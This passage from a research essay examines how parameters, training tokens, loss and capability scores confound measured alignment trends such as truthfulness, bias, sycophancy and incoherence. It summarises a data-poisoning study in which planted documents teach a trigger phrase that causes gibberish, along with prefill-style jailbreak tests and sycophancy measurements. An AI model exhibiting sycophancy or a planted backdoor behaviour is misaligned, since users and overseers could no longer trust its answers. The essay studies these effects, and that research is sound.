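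Pattern Match Suppression differs in that a tenfold increase in training tokens had about three times the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. This matches the simultaneous drops in Anthropic's models. Varying model size at a fixed number of tokens would therefore not measure the larger effect on this task.

### What the interaction means for a single size trend

According to the regression, the slope of a size trend at a given token count is

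$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial n} = \beta_N + \beta_{ND}\, d$$

With a negative interaction, the slope becomes more negative as training gets longer. The MC2 coefficients work out at −0.66 for size and −0.32 for the interaction, so the slope is about −0.15 after 4 billion tokens and −1.1 after 300 billion. A researcher who tested these models only early in training would have found almost no effect of size, although the effect was about seven times as strong by the end.

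If the Pythia pattern continued, a trend measured at 300 billion tokens would understate the harm from size in models trained on 3 trillion tokens. A straight-line regression can't show whether the pattern would continue.

Part of the interaction probably comes from the choice of tasks. Untrained models of every size answer mostly at random, so they start with similar scores. If the larger models finish lower, they must have lost more during training. Larger fully trained models were already known to score worse on the contest winners and TruthfulQA, so a negative interaction was likely. Michaelov and Bergen acknowledge that their pattern might not hold for other tasks.

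Results on Resisting Correction can depend heavily on the range of model sizes. In the contest, larger models were generally worse at copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes. In Pythia, both size and training improved performance, and only the 12-billion-parameter model declined late in training. Among Anthropic's models, only the 52-billion-parameter model declined late in training. A linear regression misses a decline confined to one model.

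The evidence on NeQA, which tests whether a model handles negation correctly, is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues report that all of Anthropic's models got worse during training, while Michaelov and Bergen describe the same results as a decline that begins at 13 billion parameters. In the Pythia models, the number of training tokens had no overall effect on performance.

### Problems with using checkpoints

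The learning-rate schedule is one problem, since a checkpoint usually has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. After 128 billion tokens, a Pythia model's learning rate was still above 60% of its peak. If lower loss makes models repeat more falsehoods, a model whose training finished at that point would have scored lower on TruthfulQA than the checkpoint did, so the Pythia results may exaggerate the effect of the last part of training. The schedule is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the regression uses checkpoints from across the run.

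The t-values are also too large. The regression treats its 64 scores as independent, but they come from only eight training runs. If a run is unusual, all its checkpoints may be unusual in the same way. In the worst case, the standard errors for size should be about 2.8 (√8) times as large. The t-value for size on MC2 would shrink to −8.7, which is still strong evidence with eight runs. MC1 and Memo Trap would also remain significant, at −3.9 and −3.6, but Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression would not.

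The token effects have a similar weakness because every Pythia model saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could affect all eight sizes at once. With the same worst-case adjustment, the token effects are still significant for Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and both versions of TruthfulQA. For Resisting Correction, neither the size effect nor the token effect would be significant.

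Repeated training runs help show how much results vary by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing the starting weights and the order of the text each time. With the originals, that makes 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. Average accuracy on common tasks was consistent between runs, and only two runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters with sudden spikes in loss. Individual answers varied more, with finished models of the same size scoring only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

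Measures of gender bias varied widely between runs, and the researchers suspect that small or poorly written tests cause much of this variation. However, the models clearly developed a sudden, strong preference for male words between about 0.2 and 2 billion tokens, while they were learning grammatical gender. The largest model in these extra runs has 410 million parameters, so the runs can't show whether the 12-billion-parameter model's late decline on Resisting Correction would happen again.

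Even neighbouring checkpoints of the same run can differ greatly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested two open model families, OLMo-3 and Apertus, on tasks where a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one task, the answers to a series of sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to work out the next sum instead of answering 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

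A single training step barely changed the models' answers, so the swings build up over many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, so the swings mainly affect tasks with a built-in trap, such as many of the contest winners. They could also explain why Modus Tollens kept flipping in Anthropic's models. Pythia's MC2 scores don't seem to have swung this way, since a simple regression explains 96% of their variation.

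Such swings can also affect how safe a model is after further training. Wen and colleagues picked one OLMo-3 checkpoint that did well on their tasks, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. They gave both the same fine-tuning, then tested them with attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the attacks and the later one 21%. The typical difference between checkpoints is probably smaller, because they chose two that differed widely on their tasks.

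### Why did more text help Chinchilla but not Pythia?

Longer training lowered Pythia's TruthfulQA scores, yet Chinchilla, which had fewer parameters than Gopher and trained on more tokens at similar compute, outscored it by 14 points or more. In the middle of the Pythia grid, the same change would hardly affect the MC2 score, because the harm from more tokens would cancel the benefit of fewer parameters. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they still conflict, because the Pythia scores give no reason to expect a gain as large as Chinchilla's.

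One possible explanation is that the trend reverses at larger scale. The largest Pythia model used about a twenty-fifth of the compute of Gopher or Chinchilla, and most of the improvement within the Gopher family came at the largest size. Pythia's decline could be the first half of a U-shaped curve, like those in PaLM. But the largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much compute as the largest Pythia model and still gave fewer true answers than the smaller GPT-3 models, so if there is a turning point, compute alone doesn't determine where it falls.

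The scoring format may matter more. Michaelov and Bergen compared the probabilities a model assigns to the wording of each answer, which favours familiar phrases such as "seven years of bad luck". Chinchilla chose a letter from a list, and a model could get better at choosing the right letter while still assigning a higher probability to the popular myth as a continuation. Format can't be the whole explanation, because Gopher's scores also rose slightly with size when the options were hidden.

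Studies of models' internal activity suggest that training can make this activity more informative about what is true, even if the models' answers don't improve. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. During the first stage of OLMo-3's pretraining, the probe's error fell from 0.286 to 0.151 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.177 to 0.103 in the 32-billion-parameter model. After a second stage, the smaller model's error was 0.105, about the same as the larger model's after the first.

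Models may also fail to use this information when they answer. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) reports that adjusting the internal activity of a fine-tuned OLMo model in a direction taken from a pretraining checkpoint raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 47% to 67%, while the share of informative answers fell only from 98% to 96%. The model apparently already had much of what it needed to answer truthfully. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that longer pretraining did not steadily improve OLMo-3's ability to tell surprising truths from common misconceptions.

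Format and scale together could account for the conflict, but the existing results don't show how much each contributes. Running both kinds of multiple choice on the same checkpoints of models as large as Chinchilla would help separate the two effects.

### Bias in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia

Comparing finished models of the same size but different training lengths avoids the learning-rate problem. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, which were trained on the same text collection, provide several such pairs, and Cerebras lowered the learning rate fully in every run. Dey and colleagues compared the two families on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

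| Parameters (Cerebras / Pythia) | Cerebras training tokens | Cerebras bias | Pythia bias, 300 billion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 / 1.4 billion | 26 billion | 57.6 | 61.8 | +4.2 |
| 2.7 / 2.8 billion | 53 billion | 61.1 | 62.9 | +1.8 |
| 6.7 / 6.9 billion | 133 billion | 63.9 | 65.6 | +1.7 |
| 13 / 12 billion | 257 billion | 65.7 | 64.0 | −1.7 |

In the first three pairs, the Pythia model had more training text and was more biased. The difference was greatest, at 4.2 points, where Pythia had over eleven times as much text. The two models in the last pair are similar in size and training length, but their scores still differ by 1.7 points, perhaps because of differences in network design or chance. Only the 4.2-point difference is clearly larger than that.

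From the first row to the last, bias also rises more in Cerebras-GPT (8.1 points) than in Pythia (2.2 points), where the amount of training text stays the same. Much of the apparent size effect in Cerebras-GPT could therefore come from training the larger models on more text. Here, more parameters and more tokens both seem to increase bias.

Dey and colleagues also compared models with similar compute and found that the Cerebras models were 1 to 2 points more biased. They suggest that compute-optimal training extracts bias from the text more efficiently. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is no larger than the noise in the last pair.

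### Sycophancy and the kind of training text

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or has given no good reason. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often PaLM models repeated a user's opinion on questions with no correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. All three models were trained on 780 billion tokens, so this is another trend with training tokens held fixed.

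The researchers also tested a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model with continued pretraining. Comparing it with the ordinary 62-billion-parameter model could have separated the effect of training tokens from that of size, but their discussion of scaling covers only differences between sizes. After extra training against sycophancy, the fine-tuned version of the model with continued pretraining became 10.0% less likely to match the user's opinion, compared with 4.7% for the fine-tuned version of the ordinary model. Longer pretraining may have made the extra training more effective, although this is only one pair of models.

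Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict on it, presented as the model's own earlier answer. They then measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

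There was no common trend with training tokens:

- **K2-Horizon 3.7B** already gave in to users at its first available checkpoint, and showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints.
- **Apertus 8B** stayed low through 15 trillion tokens. The disagreeing user raised its rate of changed verdicts by 0.10 at the end of pretraining and by 0.27 after fine-tuning on example conversations.
- **OLMo-3 7B** jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when its developers added text containing instructions to the training mix.

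Comparing checkpoints from a recent model doesn't always isolate the effect of training tokens, as the OLMo-3 result shows. Pythia's developers drew on the same mixture of text throughout training, so a later checkpoint had mainly seen more of it. Many developers now change the mixture towards the end of pretraining, so their later checkpoints have seen different text as well as more text. A plot of OLMo-3's sycophancy against tokens would show a steep rise, but Huang and Cai attribute the rise to the new kind of text.

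## Loss and capability scores as measures of scale in heavily trained model families

Parameters, training tokens and compute describe what a developer puts into a model. The same inputs can produce quite different results, because text, optimisers and training methods vary between developers and improve over time. Some researchers therefore compare models by their loss or their average score on tests of general ability. On a plot of truthfulness against loss, a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text have the same position on the loss axis if they predict text equally well.

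### Models of different sizes at equal loss

A loss axis is useful only if models with equal loss behave alike. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using checkpoints of Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity predicted accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench regardless of model size, and it predicted the models' behaviour better than size or compute did.

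In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models, mainly with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same text collection with the same tokenizer. At equal loss, the different sizes scored about the same on 12 benchmarks. On some of these, including MMLU, every size stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, a value specific to that text and tokenizer, and then improved. A threshold like this can hide an effect of size in a fixed-token sweep.

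The refitted version of DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 2.13 for a 7.1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model would need about 1.8 trillion tokens and 2.5 times as much compute to match that. A 1.4-billion-parameter model couldn't match it with any amount of text, because its limited parameter count alone adds 0.318 to the loss, slightly more than the larger model's limited parameters and data add together. Equal-loss comparisons therefore only work over a limited range of sizes.

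Comparing models of different sizes at equal loss also introduces other differences. Meta planned the same number of training tokens for every OPT model, so a large model reaches a small model's loss earlier in its training, when it has seen less text and its learning rate has had less time to fall. Xia and colleagues found that models matched this way still behave alike, which is fairly strong evidence for using loss as a measure of scale. If they had behaved differently, it would have been hard to say why.

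Early in training, OPT models of every size assigned more and more probability to grammatical sentences that contained hallucinations (invented content). Only the larger models eventually learned to give such sentences less probability. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' explanation of their TruthfulQA results, in which a lower loss makes a model repeat more falsehoods. Their questions concern myths that people often write down, whereas a good predictor should give a low probability to a sentence that nobody would write. A lower loss could therefore make a model repeat more myths while inventing less.

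Loss could account for the TruthfulQA results in Pythia. In Michaelov and Bergen's regression, tenfold increases in parameters and in tokens lowered the MC2 score by similar amounts. In the middle of their grid, at about 1 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, the refitted formula has loss falling about a quarter faster with parameters than with tokens. That is close enough for loss to be the common cause, since DeepMind fitted the formula to different text. Michaelov and Bergen also found that longer training hurt larger models more. The formula has no such interaction between parameters and tokens, so if loss is the cause, the score can't fall in a straight line with loss and must fall faster as loss gets lower.

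Bias scores allow another rough check on loss as a measure of scale. The 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model has a loss of about 1.68, interpolated from the losses of its neighbours, which is close to the 1.72 of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The two models score 63.9 and 62.9 respectively on CrowS-Pairs, a measure of bias. If bias tracked loss, their scores would be similar like this even though one model is more than twice the size of the other. However, the one-point gap is within the noise, and so is the 1.8-point gap between the Pythia model and the Cerebras model of similar size.

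Models with equal pretraining loss can still perform differently on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, produced such models by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by making the model larger, and by changing the training algorithm. They used simplified text on which models could get close to the lowest possible loss. Ordinary language models are far from that point, so the result doesn't show how much performance differs at equal loss in practice.

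Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that for a given compute budget, answering knowledge questions favoured more parameters, while writing code favoured more training text. The difference remained when they corrected for how much of each kind of text was in the training mixture. Two models can therefore have the same average loss but different strengths, with the larger one better at answering knowledge questions and the smaller one better at writing code. Measuring loss on a poorly chosen test set could also shift the estimate of the best parameter count by nearly 50%.

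This matters for truthfulness because TruthfulQA draws on factual knowledge. To reject a superstition, a model must have learned the correct answer as well as what people usually say, and learning the correct answer may depend more on parameter count than average loss does.

An equal-loss comparison tests whether size does anything beyond improving prediction. Even with a perfect loss axis, it doesn't show what happens when a developer makes the next model bigger. Suppose extra parameters make a model repeat more myths, entirely by lowering its loss. Models matched on loss will then repeat equally many, and a researcher might conclude that size is harmless. Statisticians call loss a mediator in this case because it lies on the path from the cause to the effect, so holding it fixed removes the effect.

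### Capability scores

Developers rarely publish their models' loss, and losses measured with different tokenizers aren't directly comparable. Test scores are much easier to get. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They looked for a few underlying quantities that could account for most of the differences in scores.

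They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, then the next combination that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component, roughly a weighted average of every test, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

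Ruan and colleagues write a model's position on these components as S and relate it to both its test scores and its training compute:

$$B_i \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

B_i is the model's error on test i, and γ_i holds the weights that link that test to the components. θ and ν are constants for each family f and describe how efficiently its developer turned compute into ability. Two families can have the same slope but different starting points, for example because one was trained on better text. To predict a more complicated skill, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the same components, which lets them use models from all the families at once.

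Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (compute explained over 90% of the variation). This is limited evidence for compute, because many of the families trained every size on the same number of tokens. Meta's three Llama 2 models, for instance, each trained on 2 trillion. In such a family, log C is log N plus a constant, so parameter count would give exactly the same R². A family also typically has only three to five sizes, and a straight line fits so few rising points fairly easily.

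Capability scores are more useful for comparing models between families, because later developers get more out of the same amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, places models on a single capability index and combines it with training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. A study that plotted models from 2022 and 2026 by capability would account for these software gains, which would appear as noise if the models were plotted by compute.

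Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of axis to alignment metrics in *Safetywashing*. They took the first principal component of models' scores on a set of ordinary capability tests and calculated its correlation with each of many safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, so more capable models also tended to be more truthful by this measure. This is the opposite of the 2021 trend in GPT-3. The researchers concluded that many safety tests largely track general ability, and that developers can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

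Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA among the tests that go into the component. This is reasonable for predicting skills, but plotting TruthfulQA against that component would be partly circular because the score would appear on both axes.

A strong correlation can also mean that the safety test measures the wrong thing. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest. TruthfulQA would count most of the gain in accuracy as a gain in truthfulness.

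Capability scores share the mediator problem with loss, and they make it harder to see how the matched models differ. A small model with a high capability score is always unusual in some way, such as its training data or network design. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests, so a capability axis puts the two fairly close together or favours the smaller one. To reach that level with so few parameters, LLaMA needed over three times as much text, from different sources, and a newer network design. The LLaMA model was also much more truthful on TruthfulQA, and any of these differences could be the reason, so comparing the two models at a similar level of ability might make size look harmful even if it isn't.

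### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, how to measure scale became part of a debate about regulating it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, the predictor's quality is what should be tracked. Pachocki published the perplexity of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

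Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to published loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that they had not trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

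The flat stretch in loss before 2026 makes loss hard to use as a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training, the stages after pretraining. The most important of these stages was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed.

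Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first of his three objections is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had nearly equal loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

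The other two objections concern incentives. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside capability at the end of training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models should get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

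Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki's original essay names: comparing laboratories, linking loss to evaluations that people can act on, advances outside pretraining, and not knowing the lowest loss a model could reach. They think an independent body could easily solve the first with a shared test set. They worry more about manipulation. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new tokenizer or training objective was meant to manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues still think limiting perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

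In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement in capability isn't explained by lower loss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on its tokenizer, then predicted the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (35% to 75%) didn't depend on a lower loss.

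I would not read the 52% as the share due to reinforcement learning, since the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary models to the first reasoning models, when OpenAI's scores rose sharply at equal loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading closed models, or to a world in which a limit on loss pushes everyone towards post-training.

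Some critics also suspected that OpenAI's curve reflected a growing share of code in the training text, because OpenAI measured loss on code. But in Ivanov's data on open models, loss on code, on web pages and on a miscellaneous mixture correlated strongly, and the choice hardly affected the result. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives a model fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its curve may not correct for this.

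GPT-4o and o3 have the same pretraining loss, so if one turned out to be more honest than the other, loss could not explain the difference. Plotting honesty against capability, where the two models are 22 points apart, might show a neat trend, but any part of the post-training that made o3 more capable could be the cause. Base models avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer the results from Pythia and OPT to comparisons between finished products.

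### Trillions of tokens at every size

While researchers debated better measures of scale, developers kept releasing families trained on the same number of tokens at every size, though that number grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on 15 trillion tokens or slightly more. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest, 210 for the middle one and 39 for the largest. Meta estimated that the largest was close to compute-optimal, so the family resembles the 2021 sweeps in that only the smaller models were overtrained.

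In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, every size is far beyond the compute-optimal ratio. The developer's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion training tokens. The table covers the six models that use their whole network for each token, and the last two columns apply the refitted loss formula:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | C (FLOPs) | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data |
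|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 1.7 billion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 billion | 9,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 14 billion | 2,600 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 32 billion | 1,100 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model took more compute than training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smallest model was trained on 3,000 times as many tokens as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, and the largest on 56 times as many.

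In the last step of the 2021 Gopher sweep, the main limit on loss changed from too few parameters to too little text. In Qwen3, by the formula's estimate, nearly all the avoidable loss is due to limited parameters at every size. A size trend in Qwen3 therefore comes closer than the Gopher sweep to showing the effect of size when text is plentiful, which is what OpenAI wanted from its GPT-3 sweep. However, the estimate relies on a very long extrapolation, and additive formulas are less accurate for such heavily overtrained models.

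The confounding remains, since tokens per parameter still fall as the models grow, here from 60,000 to 1,100. There is evidence that this ratio matters even when it is high. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Small Qwen3 models have many times as many tokens per parameter. If long pretraining makes small models harder to adjust, they may also respond less well to safety training, and a chart of the finished models would make this look like a benefit of size.

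Forecasts based on model size are as vulnerable to changes in the amount of training data as they were in 2021. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, half as many as its successor, Qwen3. Using a size trend measured in Qwen2.5 to predict the larger Qwen3 models would have meant assuming that another 18 trillion tokens made no difference.

### Distillation

The smaller models in current families also often learn from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to match the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the single next token used in ordinary pretraining. The student can also train on text that the teacher has written.

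Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model and training the results using probabilities from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. In a comparison of Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the two smallest therefore come from a different process than the rest, and their behaviour depends partly on that of larger models in the comparison.

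After pretraining, Alibaba put the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the largest model in the family through the full sequence of post-training, including reinforcement learning. It trained the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by distillation from these larger models instead. According to the technical report, distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of the full sequence and worked better for small models. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models therefore differ in both size and training method, and a difference in their results could come from either.

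The 6ND rule also undercounts the compute used for distillation. Training a 1-billion-parameter student takes about 6 billion operations per token. If an 8-billion-parameter teacher has to process the same token to supply its probabilities, that takes another 16 billion, more than twice as much as the student's own training. The rule omits both these operations and the compute used to train the teacher, so distilled models will look surprisingly efficient when plotted against compute estimated this way.

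Distillation could distort alignment trends in either direction. A student model may inherit its teacher's honesty, which would flatten a trend that would have appeared if models of each size had been trained independently. It may also copy the teacher's confident manner without the knowledge behind it, which would make small models look worse than their size alone would.

### Incoherence and size in Qwen3

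Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen3 family to study how models fail as they grow. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they ask whether a capable model's errors will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of unrelated blunders. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

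Incoherence ranges from 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time (only bias) to 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right one (only variance).

Across the tasks and models the researchers tested, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that "scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence."

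Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.10 and 0.06. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.16, but incoherence rises from 25% to 38%. Similarly, in a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimisation algorithm and found that bias fell faster with size than variance did. A larger model that is more incoherent therefore doesn't necessarily make more mistakes.

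Size, compute or tokens per parameter could have caused the Qwen3 trend, since all three changed together, as usual. Distillation is a more specific worry, because the post-training method may directly affect how much a model's answers vary. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few successful kinds of answer, while a distilled model learns to reproduce the spread of its teacher's answers. A researcher could check for this by leaving out the 32-billion-parameter model and seeing whether the trend remains among the distilled sizes. Distillation is less likely to explain the difference between easy and hard questions, because the same models answered both, and a change in training method would have to affect the two in opposite directions.

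The conclusion that scale won't eliminate incoherence is reasonably well supported if "scale" means adding parameters to a model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen3 comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer used more text or gave every model size the full sequence of reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that scaled tokens with size

The token count matters even more in studies of the training text itself. In a data-poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the text that a developer will collect, hoping to teach the model a hidden behaviour. An attacker might need to control a certain share of the text or only a certain number of documents. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a fixed-token sweep, because 250 documents are the same share of the text for every model.

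Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute designed an experiment that separates them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that would teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase. For 250 documents, the design looks like this:

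| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned documents per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 20.8 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 6.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 250 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 1.0 |

The number of documents stays the same down the table, while their share of the text falls more than twentyfold. If the attack's success depends on that share, the attack should get much harder as models grow.

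Parameters and clean text still rise together in these runs, so a greater vulnerability in larger models could in principle offset a smaller share of poison. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, which gives runs at 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and at 20, 40 and 80 billion for the 2-billion-parameter model. Within each size, only the amount of text changes. The smaller model's longest run and the larger model's shortest use almost the same amount of text, while the number of parameters more than triples. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds, 72 models in all, so they could also measure chance variation, which was not possible with the single runs of 2021.
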